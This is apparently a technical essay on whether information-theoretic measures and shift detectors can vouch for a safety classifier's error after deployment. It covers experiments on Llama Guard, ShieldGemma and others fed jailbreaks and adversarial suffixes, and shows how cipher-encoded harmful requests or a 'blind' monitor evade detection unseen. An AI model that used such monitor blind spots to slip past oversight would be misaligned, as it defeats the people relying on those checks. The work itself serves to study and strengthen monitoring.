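The theorems matter more for the mutual informations. A single training run provides only one draw of the pair (S,W), so a developer would need 1,000 runs to prove that I(S;W) is as large as 18.8 nats. Theorem 1 requires an upper limit on I(S;W) anyway, and the upper limits in the earlier sections came from counting thresholds or bits, not from measurement. For I(X;T), the ceiling makes a low estimate weak evidence that the true value is low. If a method reports a guaranteed lower limit of 20 nats from 10,000 prompts, I(X;T) may be 25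 nats or 2,500.

McAllester and Stratos suggest another way to estimate mutual information, as the difference between two entropies. This method gave realistic values in their experiments, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound on the true value.

### Assumptions that make the shift measurable

Bu and colleagues and Han and colleagues avoid infinite errors by assuming a cap, u, on the ratio of P to Q. If no prompt is more than u times as common in training as in deployment, D(P‖Q) is at most ln u and total variation is at most 1 − 1/u. In the earlier example where a tenth of the traffic is new, u is 1/0.9, so the limits are 0.105 nats and 0.10. These limits follow from the assumption alone, so computing them requires no deployment prompts.

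With a cap u, samples can in principle refine the estimate, but Han and colleagues show that this takes more than k·u/ln k deployment samples, up to a constant factor, where k is the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than any sample could contain.

An operator can make k small by sorting prompts into categories, such as languages. Suppose English makes up 90% of 10,000 training prompts and 87% of 10,000 deployment prompts. With 95% confidence, the true shares differ by at most 6 percentage points. If the distribution of prompts within each category has not changed, total variation is also at most 0.06, and the operator can add 6 percentage points to a certificate to account for the shift.

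However, the counts cannot test that assumption. If users' English prompts grew to a million tokens each, the share of prompts in English would stay the same. Without the assumption, the measured distance is only a lower bound on the true distance, because sorting prompts into categories can hide differences within a category.

### Detecting that scores have changed

Most monitoring in practice only checks whether the distribution has changed. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* describes the usual method for neural networks, which requires no labels. A statistical test compares the last layers' outputs or embeddings for recent inputs with those for a reference sample.

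Leong tested this approach on four safety classifiers: a fine-tuned DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, or harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes. Leong ran each combination of classifier and prompt kind with 20 random seeds and with windows of 100 and 200 prompts, for a total of 800 test cells.

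The detector recorded the classifier's score for each prompt and compared the scores in the latest window with those from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The KS statistic is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of recent scores below the cut-off and the share of early scores below it. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

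The detector succeeded in 694 of the 800 cells, or 86.8%. A cell counted as a success if the detector raised its first alarm after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. It never missed a shift completely. In the 106 failures, it raised an alarm before the switch, on the unshifted stream, or both. With windows of 100, successful alarms came on average 39.7 prompts after the switch.

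This was an easy test in one respect, because all the traffic changed at once. Leong also simulated streams in which only some of the prompts were of the new kind. The KS detector caught at least 80% of these shifts only when about 20% of the prompts were new, and it took about 365 prompts to detect them. CUSUM and EWMA, two methods that add up small deviations over time, could detect shifts when only 4% of the prompts were new, but took more than 900 prompts. It is unclear how well CUSUM would work on real traffic. On mixed harmless traffic, it raised false alarms on every stream in one run and on only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not find out why.

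### Changed scores and lost accuracy

Leong points out that the experiment measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which a good classifier should score differently. A perfect monitor would score every harmless prompt 0 and every harmful prompt 1, so the detector would soon raise an alarm even though the monitor had made no mistakes. A monitor that gave harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones would miss every attack, and there would be no change in scores to detect.

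The long texts provide an accidental example. The test program kept only the first 1,000 characters of each, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts, so the classifiers scored only the harmless text around it. The detector still raised alarms quickly, after an average of 24 to 47 prompts depending on the classifier.

The delay doesn't measure the size of the shift either. On paraphrased prompts, the delay averaged 28 prompts for DeBERTa and 86 for ShieldGemma. The change in traffic was the same for both, so the difference in delay must come from how the classifiers score the prompts.

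Varied but harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. Leong built a stream of 3,768 harmless prompts from general requests, chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and ran the detector on DeBERTa's scores. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Before this test, Leong had removed all prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. If those prompts were harmless, the classifier was wrong about most of the creative writing, which would be a serious loss of accuracy that occurred before the detector received any scores.

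### When density ratios collapse

After an alarm, an operator would like to know how the distribution has changed. One approach is to estimate a density ratio for each reference prompt, meaning how common that prompt is in deployment relative to the reference data. Importance weighting, a method for reusing old labels after a shift, depends on these ratios. Averaging the negative logarithm of the ratio over training prompts would also give an estimate of D(P‖Q).

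Leong estimated the ratios by training a logistic regression to distinguish the embeddings of 300 reference prompts from those of 200 new ones. The more confidently it assigned a prompt to the reference set, the lower the ratio. Leong limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10.

For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the logistic regression separated the two groups perfectly, and every reference prompt received the minimum ratio of 0.1. The estimate of D(P‖Q) therefore depends entirely on the chosen minimum. A minimum of 0.1 gives ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which would be enough to make the shifted bound vacuous, and a minimum of 0.01 would have given up to 4.6 nats on the same data.

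Perfect separation can occur even when the shift is small. These classifiers' embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary can almost always split 500 points in 768 dimensions into any two groups. Leong checked this by randomly dividing Text-Moderation's reference prompts into two groups, with no shift between them. The logistic regression still sorted 94% of them correctly, but it did little better than chance on prompts it had not seen. DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 dimensions and did not collapse, so the number of dimensions is not the only factor.

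Compressing the embeddings of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma to 32 dimensions restored some variation in the ratios. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's ratios collapsed again, and at 128 both models' ratios collapsed. An estimate of the divergence from these embeddings would therefore depend heavily on how many dimensions the analyst keeps.

### What an alarm or its absence implies

An alarm from a shift detector can establish a lower limit on the shift. In *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) train a discriminator to guess whether an input came from training or deployment, and test it on inputs it has not yet learned from. Its average accuracy is one half if the two distributions are the same and at most (1 + TV(P,Q))/2 if they differ, so accuracy above one half sets a minimum for TV(P,Q).

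Suppose a discriminator correctly identifies the source of 1,200 of 2,000 new prompts, half from each source. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy is at least 57.8%, so the total variation between the sources is at least 0.15. In the previous section, a monitor with 50 mistakes on 1,000 test prompts had an error limit of 16.3% if total variation was at most 0.10. The discriminator's result contradicts that assumption, so the limit is no longer proven.

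The alarm does not provide a new limit, because total variation could be anywhere between 0.15 and 1, and the monitor's error might not have changed at all. An alarm is therefore a good reason to label some recent prompts, but it doesn't give a value for the shift term.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Jang and colleagues can limit the false-alarm rate at each step without assuming anything about how the distributions differ, but to limit the rate of missed shifts they must assume that the discriminator can tell the two distributions apart. If it can't, either the distributions are close or the discriminator is sensitive to the wrong differences.

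Leong's detector can miss a shift that raises the monitor's error. If a tenth of the traffic is new, the distribution of scores can change by at most 0.10. The alarm threshold in one of the DeBERTa tests was 0.29, so the detector would usually miss a change of this size in a single window, even though the monitor's error could rise by 10 percentage points. If the new prompts were harmful and the monitor gave them the low scores typical of harmless ones, the distribution of scores might not change at all.

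None of these detectors uses labels, so they would also miss a change in the harm policy. A test that raises no alarm therefore gives the operator no added justification for setting the shift term to zero, unless they assume the detector would have detected any shift that matters.

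## Does little information between inputs and the monitor's representation vouch for its measured error?

Samples of prompts can't put a ceiling on the distance between training and deployment. A tempting alternative is the representation information I(X;T), which measures how much the monitor's internal vector T reveals about a prompt X. It seems to require only the monitor and some unlabelled traffic. The argument for relying on it has two premises:

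1. On deployment prompts, I(X;T) is small.
2. If I(X;T) is small, the monitor's deployment error is close to its measured error.
3. So the operator can trust the measured error.

By Theorem 1, the expected generalization gap is small when I(S;W), the information between the training sample and the parameters, is small. Premise 2 instead uses I(X;T), the information between the inputs and the monitor's representation. Lemma 1 holds for any two variables, so we can apply it to X and T, but it then limits how much an average changes when each prompt is given another prompt's representation. That comparison involves neither the training sample nor the measured error, so the result doesn't bound the generalization gap.

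### Why compression might help

Premise 2 has a serious idea behind it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines the information bottleneck as a search over all ways of computing T from X for the one that makes I(X;T) as small as possible while keeping I(Y;T), the information about the label, above a chosen level. A monitor needs information about whether a prompt asks for a bomb, but not about whether it is polite. If T leaves out the politeness, the head can't learn that the harmful prompts in the training sample happened to be polite.

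Counting makes this precise in a simple case. Suppose the developer fixed the encoder, the layers that turn X into T, before drawing the training sample S. If T has only 32 possible values, the head assigns one of two labels to each value, so there are 2³² possible heads. With 10,000 training prompts, by the counting argument from earlier sections, every head's error on fresh data from P is at most 3.5 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 possible values, the margin is 18.7 points. If the values are equally likely, I(X;T) is 3.5 nats for 32 values and 6.9 nats for 1,000.

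There is also some experimental support. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a network trained with the variational information bottleneck, which penalizes an upper bound on I(X;T). On handwritten digits, it made fewer test errors than a standard network and resisted small malicious changes to the images that caused errors in the deterministic networks every time. They attribute this resistance to the random noise in its encoder, though, so low information may not be the only cause.

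### What Kawaguchi and colleagues proved

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, give the most direct theorem linking a representation's information to the generalization gap. If the encoder is fixed independently of S, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

L(w,P) − L(w,S) ≤ G₃ √((I(X;T|Y) ln 2 + G₂)/n) + G₁/√n.

The formula contains ln 2 because information is measured in bits. I(X;T|Y) is the information that T carries about the prompt beyond its label. Since the monitor computes T from X alone, I(X;T) = I(X;T|Y) + I(Y;T). A flag that is always right has I(X;T|Y) = 0, because it reveals nothing except the label, while its I(X;T) equals the label's entropy. Only the information in T beyond the label therefore increases the theorem's bound. G₁, G₂ and G₃ depend on δ, the losses and the encoder, and Kawaguchi and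 colleagues treat them as growing at most logarithmically with n.

Most developers train the encoder on S as well. In that case the theorem replaces I(X;T|Y) with

I(X;T|Y) + I(S;φ),

where φ is the trained encoder, and G₁ also grows with I(S;φ). The new term is the encoder's own training information. The theorem allows any layer to serve as T, and the best one gives the bound. If the output layer serves as T, the whole network is the encoder and the representation term disappears. Only the training information of the whole monitor is left, as in Theorem 1.

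The extra term is necessary because an encoder can memorize its training data. If the encoder stores the harmful prompts in S and outputs 1 for those prompts and 0 for all others, the monitor's training error is zero. If prompts almost never repeat, T is 0 for nearly every fresh prompt, so I(X;T) is close to zero. But if half of all prompts are harmful, the monitor's error on fresh prompts is about 50%. An earlier conjecture bounded the gap using I(X;T) alone. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah with the counterexample that refuted it for learned encoders.

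The theorem also assumes that the training examples, the fresh data and the prompts in I(X;T|Y) all come from a single distribution P, with the training examples drawn independently. The information in premise 1 is measured on deployment prompts instead, so it isn't the quantity the theorem uses. If the measured error comes from an untouched test set, the binomial limit already covers fresh data from P, and the theorem isn't needed for them. Neither the binomial limit nor the theorem covers the change from P to Q.

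### How well the numbers track the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 image classifiers on 15,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared information estimates with the generalization gap in the loss. The correlation was 0.71 for the smallest value of I(X;T|Y) across five layers, 0.29 for the training information of the whole network, and 0.85 for the smallest sum of the two terms in the theorem. So the representation term helped predict which networks overfitted, and adding the encoder's training information improved the prediction.

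These estimates can be used to rank networks, but they are too large to guarantee a small gap. For the network with the lowest test loss, the smallest sum was about 21,500. This makes √(21,500 × ln 2/15,000) about 1, so with G₃ = 1 the bound would allow a gap of 100 percentage points before counting the other terms.

Premise 1 also leaves out a trade-off across layers. In the same network, the estimate of I(X;T|Y) fell from about 57,800 at the input to 5,300 at the last hidden layer, while the encoder's training information rose from zero to 5.8 million. An analyst who reports only I(X;T|Y) could therefore make a network look better by choosing a later layer.

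### The 2019 study of shifted test data

Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviour of the Empirical Cross-Entropy Beyond the Training Distribution*, come closer to the proposal because they let the test distribution differ from the training distribution. They trained classifiers on 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on ordinary digits and on digits shifted by up to five pixels and rotated by up to 45 degrees. Their three types of encoder all added randomness to T, and a penalty weight λ controlled how strongly training favoured compression.

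For each value of λ, they computed the average cross-entropy on many test sets of 100 images and compared these averages with the expected cross-entropy, approximated with 5,000 images. They recorded the gap that 95% of the test sets stayed within and plotted it beside the square root of an upper bound on I(X;T). Both curves generally fell as λ increased, for all three encoders and on both kinds of digits. For one encoder, the curves even matched better on the distorted digits.

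The study measured a different gap from the one in premise 2, so this result is not evidence for that premise. It used the same distribution for the small test sets and the expected loss. When the test digits were distorted, both sides used distorted digits. The gap was therefore the sampling error of a labelled sample from Q and did not involve an error rate measured on P. The paper's theorem is about this same gap, for a classifier independent of the test sample.

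With 100 labelled deployment prompts, Hoeffding's inequality keeps this sampling error within 13.6 points for the 0–1 loss, with 95% confidence and whatever the monitor, so an operator doesn't need I(X;T) to limit it. Cross-entropy has no fixed range, so an information measure could be more useful there. But even a gap of zero does not imply a good classifier. A classifier that gives all ten digits the same probability for every image has an I(X;T) of zero, and its gap is also zero because its cross-entropy is always ln 10, but it is right only one time in ten.

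The evidence that information tracks the gap is also fairly weak. Vera and colleagues plotted information and the gap on separate axes to remove unknown constants, so they compared the shapes of the two curves but not their sizes. Changing λ changes the whole classifier, so both curves could fall without one causing the other. The study shows that compressed classifiers can have steadier average losses on shifted data, but this doesn't help an operator whose labels all come from P.

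### Five monitors under one shift

Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful in training and 30% in deployment. The table compares five monitors, with I(X;T) measured on deployment prompts. For the two flags, T is the verdict itself.

| Monitor | I(X;T) in nats | Error on P | Error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "harmless" | 0 | 1% | 30% |
| Flag that is always right | 0.61 | 0% | 0% |
| Flag that is always wrong | 0.61 | 100% | 100% |
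| Right in training, blind to all deployment prompts | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| One-to-one representation with a correct head | maximal | 0% | 0% |

The always-harmless monitor satisfies premise 1 perfectly. T is the same for every prompt, so I(X;T) is zero under any distribution. The monitor doesn't change after deployment, but its error rises by 29 points because harmful prompts are more common. If the developer chose this monitor without looking at any data, I(S;W) is zero too. Theorem 1 still holds, since the expected gap on fresh data from P is zero. The total variation bound from earlier also holds, because the distance between P and Q is at least 0.29.

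Training for compression can produce a monitor that ignores the prompt. A common form of the bottleneck problem minimizes I(X;T) − βI(Y;T), where β sets the value of information about the label. Because T can't contain more information about the label than about the prompt, a T that ignores the prompt is a solution whenever β is 1 or less, as Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei point out. Such a monitor has to give every prompt the same answer or answer at random.

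The two flags carry identical information about the input, and no yes/no output can carry more than 0.693 nats, whether it is right or wrong. Every monitor ends in such an output, so an analyst who is free to choose which layer counts as T can make premise 1 true of any monitor. I(X;T) also doesn't depend on the labels. If a new harm policy reversed every label, the first flag's error would jump from 0% to 100% while I(X;T) stayed at 0.61 nats.

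The blind monitor is the most worrying row. Suppose all deployment prompts are in a new language, and the monitor maps every one to the same vector, which its head labels harmless. Its held-out error on P and its I(X;T) on deployment prompts are both zero, yet it misses every harmful prompt. The information is zero because the monitor no longer distinguishes between prompts, so low representation information in deployment can be a sign of failure.

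A large I(X;T) does not by itself cause errors, as the last monitor shows. Suppose the policy bans prompts that contain any name from a list of chemicals. An encoder could copy the whole prompt into T and add one digit that records whether a listed name occurs. No two prompts have the same T, so I(X;T) is as large as possible. A head that reads only the added digit makes no errors on P, Q or any other distribution under the same policy.

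### When the information doesn't depend on the monitor

Real networks often behave like the one-to-one monitor. Most monitors compute T deterministically, so the same prompt always gives the same vector. If different prompts also give different vectors, T determines the prompt and I(X;T) equals the entropy of X.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that this happens for almost all weights when the network's activation functions are strictly increasing, like the S-shaped tanh function. Even a layer with few neurons can keep a finite set of inputs apart through tiny differences in its output, and such differences also make the information infinite for continuous inputs. For a test set of 10,000 different prompts, each counted once, the information is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats for every such network, trained or untrained. ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can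 merge some inputs, so the information can differ between ReLU networks.

When a layer gives different prompts different representations, a small I(X;T) shows only that the traffic has low entropy. If users sent only twenty different prompts, for example, I(X;T) could not exceed 3.0 nats, however accurate or inaccurate the monitor was.

To get a number that varies between networks, researchers usually blur T before measuring. Binning divides each neuron's output into intervals and records only the interval. Wide bins give a small estimate, and sufficiently narrow ones give the entropy of the inputs again. The other method adds random noise. If T is a single normal variable with standard deviation 1, the estimate is 0.35 nats when the noise has standard deviation 1, 2.3 nats at 0.1, and 4.6 nats at 0.01. If the noise is added only for the analysis, the estimate describes a noisy version of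 the monitor rather than the monitor itself.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Kawaguchi and colleagues set the noise in two ways, and this choice greatly affected the results. For the input layer, the rank correlation between the information estimate and the gap in loss was 0.73 with one method and −0.07 with the other. At this layer T is the image itself, so the true information cannot depend on a network's weights. The 0.73 probably reflects how the noise was chosen, since that procedure also used the later layers. One estimate for the input layer was about 59,400, although an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image contains only 24,576 bits. The estimator is an upper bound, so it can exceed the image's size, but an excess this large shows how loose the bound can be.

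Kawaguchi and colleagues correct for binning by adding 2C to the bound, where C is the most that binning can change the loss on any example. Wider bins reduce the information but may increase C, so widening them doesn't necessarily tighten the bound. For a monitor's 0–1 loss, C is either 0 or 1. If binning flips the verdict on even one possible prompt, C is 1 and the corrected bound is vacuous.

Early experiments with tanh networks suggested that I(X;T) first rises and then falls during training, and that the fall explains why networks generalize. In later experiments, it did not fall when ReLU replaced tanh, although the networks classified about as well. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested five activation functions in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* and saw the fall only with tanh. They propose a different measure, also estimated by binning, that falls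 for all five. It is based on how much the input features reveal jointly beyond what they reveal separately.

According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, the binned estimates had been measuring clustering rather than lost information. The representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together until many shared a bin. This can happen while the true I(X;T) stays constant.

### Replacing information with description length

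Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, conclude that I(X;T) is the wrong measure even when Q equals P. They cite its infinite values and the evidence about clustering, and also object that it ignores how simple the encoder is. Any one-to-one scrambling of T leaves I(X;T) unchanged, even one that leaves the head unable to do its task.

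They also doubt that the theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues gives useful numbers. The training information I(S;φ) can grow with the sample, so the bound need not shrink as n increases. G₂ also contains the entropy of any noise in T. The sum of this entropy and I(X;T|Y) is the entropy of T given the label, which adding noise generally doesn't reduce. This second objection doesn't apply to a deterministic encoder, where the noise term is zero, but it does matter if the analyst adds noise to make I(X;T|Y) small.

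Their most damaging objection concerns G₃, a sum over the typical values of T. Suppose T has a million equally likely values within each class, and the head mislabels 5% of them. The paper's formula then gives a G₃ of 100. With 10,000 training prompts, the first term of the bound alone exceeds 3, or 300 percentage points. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays moderate if the terms in the sum shrink fast enough, but in this example they are all equal.

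Sefidgaran and colleagues replace the information about one prompt with the length of a joint description. Take the n training examples and n ghost examples from P, like those of Steinke and Zakynthinou. A prior assigns probabilities to the whole list of 2n representations. It may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must not change if two examples with the same label swap representations. Let M be the expected KL divergence from the actual distribution of the list to this prior. For K labels, they prove that

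E[L(W,P) − L(W,S)] ≤ 2√((2M + K + 2)/n).

If all harmful prompts share one representation and all harmless prompts share another, swapping prompts within a class doesn't change the list of representations. The prior can then predict the list exactly, so M is zero and the bound is 4 points for a monitor trained on 10,000 prompts.

The memorizing encoder gives harmful training prompts a 1 and harmful ghosts a 0, and the prior can't depend on which prompts were used for training. If half of all prompts are harmful, M is about n ln 2 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a monitor whose true gap is 50 points. I(X;T) is still close to zero for this encoder.

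A representation that gives every prompt its own vector also has a very large M, even if the vectors form two tight clusters. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore allow rounding. They describe a simplified encoder and add the resulting change in the expected gap to the bound. In one of their examples, X is a number between 0 and 1, and T is −1 + X/5 if X is below one half and 1 + X/5 otherwise. I(X;T) is infinite, but recording only the cluster takes one bit and changes T by less than 0.05 on average.

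A penalty based on this idea improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2.5 points over the variational information bottleneck. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) later tightened the bound. When the training error is zero, the new bound shrinks roughly in proportion to M/n instead of the square root of M/n. According to the same paper, experiments have found no consistent relation between mutual information and the generalization gap. The correlations on CIFAR-10 are a partial counterexample, but they are hard to rely on because they depend on the choice of noise.

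Description length, unlike mutual information with the inputs, does relate a representation to overfitting, but it doesn't limit how much the error changes between P and Q, because the training and ghost examples all come from P. The always-harmless monitor has M = 0, and its error still rises from 1% under P to 30% under Q.

### What small representation information can support

If the encoder was fixed in advance and T has few possible values, the head's training error is a good guide to its error on fresh data from P. In the example with 32 values, the margin was 3.5 points. To extend this to deployment, the operator has to assume a limit on the shift. Assuming that the total variation between P and Q is at most 0.10 adds 10 points to the margin, however small I(X;T) is, and brings it to 13.5 points in the example.

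A variant of the proposal does survive a shift, but it concerns the miss rate instead of the overall error. Form a pool with equal numbers of harmful prompts from training and from deployment, and let J be the mutual information between prompt and representation within this pool. Where a prompt comes from can affect the verdict only through the prompt, so the verdict holds at most J nats about the source. Applying Lemma 1 to the source and the verdict then gives

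|miss rate on Q − miss rate on P| ≤ √(2J).

The same argument, applied to a pool of harmless prompts, limits the change in the false-alarm rate. For the always-harmless monitor, J is zero, and the miss rate is 100% both before and after deployment. Its overall error rises only because harmful prompts become more common. For the blind monitor, J is large because the pool includes the training prompts that it handled correctly. Measuring the information only on deployment prompts does not distinguish the two monitors.

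The result is valid but hard to use. The bound keeps the change in the miss rate within 10 points only if J is at most 0.005 nats. For a deterministic monitor, J is at least the entropy of its verdicts. If the monitor misses 5% of the pooled harmful prompts, that entropy is 0.2 nats, and the bound allows a change of 63 points. For J to be as low as 0.005, the monitor would have to miss either fewer than about one in 1,700 of these prompts or nearly all of them. To form the pool, the operator would also need to know which deployment prompts are harmful, and could use those labels to count the misses directly.

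A more promising assumption is that T leaves out whichever feature of the inputs will change. Suppose only the mix of languages changes, and prompts within each language stay the same. If T carries no information about the language of a harmful prompt, the miss rate is the same in every language, so the new mix can't change it. T may still carry a lot of information about the rest of the prompt. But the developer has to know which feature will change and check, with labelled prompts in each language, that T leaves it out.

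## Does it help to compare the monitor's representations before and after deployment?

I(T;G) measures how much information the representation T carries about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, where G again records the source of each prompt in a pool with equal numbers from P and Q. It requires no labels, and it is more relevant than I(X;T) measured on deployment prompts alone, which involves no comparison with the test data.

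I(T;G) detects the blind monitor from the previous section, which gives every deployment prompt the same vector. If that vector never occurs in testing, T determines whether each prompt came from testing or deployment, and I(T;G) reaches its maximum of ln 2.

### Information about a prompt's source

Write P_T and Q_T for the distributions of T in testing and in deployment, and M for their equal mixture. Across the whole pool T follows M, and once we know the source it follows P_T or Q_T. The mutual information is the average KL divergence from these two distributions to M:

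I(T;G) = ½ D(P_T‖M) + ½ D(Q_T‖M).

The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P_T and Q_T. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is ln 2 if they have no values in common.

As long as nobody updates the monitor, it computes T from the prompt alone, so T can't reveal more about the source than the prompt does. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X;G) = I(T;G) + I(X;G|T),

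and the last term can't be negative. So I(T;G) is at most I(X;G), which is a case of the data-processing inequality.

I(X;G) can be much larger than I(T;G). If every deployment prompt contains a new typing error, as in the earlier example, and nothing else changes, I(X;G) is ln 2. But if the encoder gives each misspelled prompt the same T as the correct version, I(T;G) is zero and the monitor's error doesn't change. In this case, comparing representations works much better than comparing prompts.

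### The same representations with forty times the error

The monitor's verdict depends only on the representation T, but whether that verdict is wrong also depends on the label Y. The probability of a label given T can change while the distribution of T stays the same, even when the prompts undergo only covariate shift.

Suppose an encoder can't decode a certain cipher and gives harmful requests written in it the same representation, A, as ordinary harmless prompts. All other harmful requests have representation B.

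| Kind of prompt | T | Verdict | Share in testing | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompt | A | harmless | 49.5% | 30% |
| Harmful request in cipher | A | harmless | 0.5% | 20% |
| Openly harmful request | B | harmful | 50% | 50% |

Half of all prompts have representation A both before and after deployment, so I(T;G) is zero. Among these prompts, the harmful share rises from 1% to 40%. The monitor's error rises from 0.5% to 20%, and its miss rate from 1% to 29%. A detector that uses only T, or scores computed from T, can't detect this change however much traffic it processes.

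The correct label of every prompt stays the same, so this is pure covariate shift in the prompts. If the mix within each kind of prompt doesn't change, I(X;G) is 0.071 nats. For the representations, the total shift splits into

I(T,Y;G) = I(T;G) + I(Y;G|T),

where the first term is zero and the second is 0.071 nats. The encoder has turned all of the covariate shift into concept shift, which unlabelled data can't reveal.

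Applying Lemma 1 to the source and the 0–1 loss gives a valid bound for any fixed monitor:

|L(w,Q) − L(w,P)| ≤ √(2[I(T;G) + I(Y;G|T)]).

In the cipher example, it allows the error to change by up to 38 points, and the true change is 19.5. An operator who left out the second term would conclude that the error can't change at all.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" is correct for both sets of inputs. If an encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs, both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but label 1 belongs to the upper half in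 training and the lower half in deployment. For any classifier that reads this representation, the training and deployment error rates add up to 100%, so a classifier that is perfect in training is always wrong in deployment.

### When harmful prompts become more common

If the distribution of T doesn't change, the monitor flags the same share of prompts as before. Suppose the harmful share of traffic rises from 1% to 30%. The share of flagged prompts can differ from the harmful share by no more than the error rate, so the errors before and after deployment must add up to at least 29 points. More generally, if the harmful share moves from p to q, then

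L(w,P) + L(w,Q) ≥ |q − p| − TV(P_T,Q_T).

The conference version of Zhao and colleagues' paper, *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proves a related lower bound based on Jensen–Shannon divergences. That bound is weaker in this example, at about 7 points.

So if harm becomes more common and a monitor's representations don't change, the monitor must be doing badly on at least one of the two distributions. The always-harmless monitor from the previous section is an example, because its T never changes.

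### What the label adds once T is known

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, call I(Y;G|T) the latent concept shift. They measure a classifier's error as the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to its predicted ones. Their first result implies that, for any head that reads T, the testing and deployment errors sum to at least 2·I(Y;G|T) when the pool contains equal parts of each. This lower bound is 0.14 nats in the cipher example, so no single head can fit both distributions exactly.

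The deployment error is the sum of the information about the label that the encoder lost and the head's error given what is left. If the head assigns representation A a 1% probability of harm, as it did in testing, its deployment error is 0.92 nats. Retraining the head on deployment labels could remove 0.59 nats, but 0.34 would remain because T doesn't distinguish requests in cipher from harmless prompts.

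Federici and colleagues bound the error of the head's predictions in deployment when the latent concept shift is small and the predictions are accurate in testing. The bound applies separately to each value of T, and only to values that occur both before and after deployment. The test data provide no guarantee for new values.

The latent concept shift itself depends on deployment labels. To limit it without them, Federici and colleagues use a recorded factor E, such as the language or kind of a prompt. If a prompt's source depends only on E and independent chance, then

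I(Y;G|T) ≤ I(Y;E|T).

A developer can try to train an encoder that makes the right-hand side, I(Y;E|T), small, so that E reveals little more about the label once T is known. But the inequality requires the value for the whole pool, including deployment. If E is the kind of prompt in the table above, I(Y;E|T) is 0.25 nats for the pool but only 0.03 in testing, where requests in cipher are rare. The testing value is less than half the latent concept shift of 0.071, so it is not a valid upper bound.

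If the source depends on the label as well as on E, a different inequality applies:

I(Y;G|T) ≤ I(Y;G) + I(E;T|Y).

I(Y;G) measures how much the share of harmful prompts changes. The other term is zero if T and E are independent among prompts with the same label.

Federici and colleagues tested these conditions on coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicted the label much better in training than in deployment. In one variant, some digits were more common in some training environments than in others. Minimizing I(Y;E|T) improved performance there, but making T independent of the environment did not, because the digit's shape revealed the environment just as its colour did. In another variant, labels were more common in some environments, and only minimizing I(E;T|Y) reduced the head's part of the error without discarding everything in the picture. Which condition works therefore depends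 on how the data arise, which an operator may not know in advance.

### Many deployments instead of one

The analysis by Dong and colleagues covers many deployment settings, or domains, which could be countries or customers. It treats each domain D as a random draw from one population and requires the deployment domains to be independent of the training ones. For a fixed monitor and the 0–1 loss, the probability that the error in a random domain differs from the average over all domains by at least ε is at most

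√(I(T,Y;D)/2) / ε.

This still involves the labels. A second theorem replaces I(T,Y;D) with I(T;D), which needs only representations. The probability that the error exceeds the average by at least ε is then at most

[√(I(T;D)/2) + 2L*] / ε,

where L* is the lowest average error that any head reading T could achieve. Dong and colleagues conclude that matching representations helps when L* is low.

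In the cipher example, if we treat testing and deployment as two equally likely domains, I(T;D) is zero but L* is 10.25%. By the same argument, the average distance between a domain's error and the overall average is at most 2L*, or 20.5 points. The true value is 9.75 points, so the theorem holds, but only because the bound includes L*, which requires deployment labels to compute.

Dong and colleagues described L* as an indicator of label noise in their 2024 preprint. That is misleading here, since every prompt has one certain label and L* comes entirely from an encoder that merges prompts with opposite labels. In the 2025 journal version, they instead call L* the best achievable risk. Both versions compare a domain with the average over domains, and an operator who has measured the error in only one domain doesn't know that average. A new law or a new attack is also hard to see as a random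 draw from a known population.

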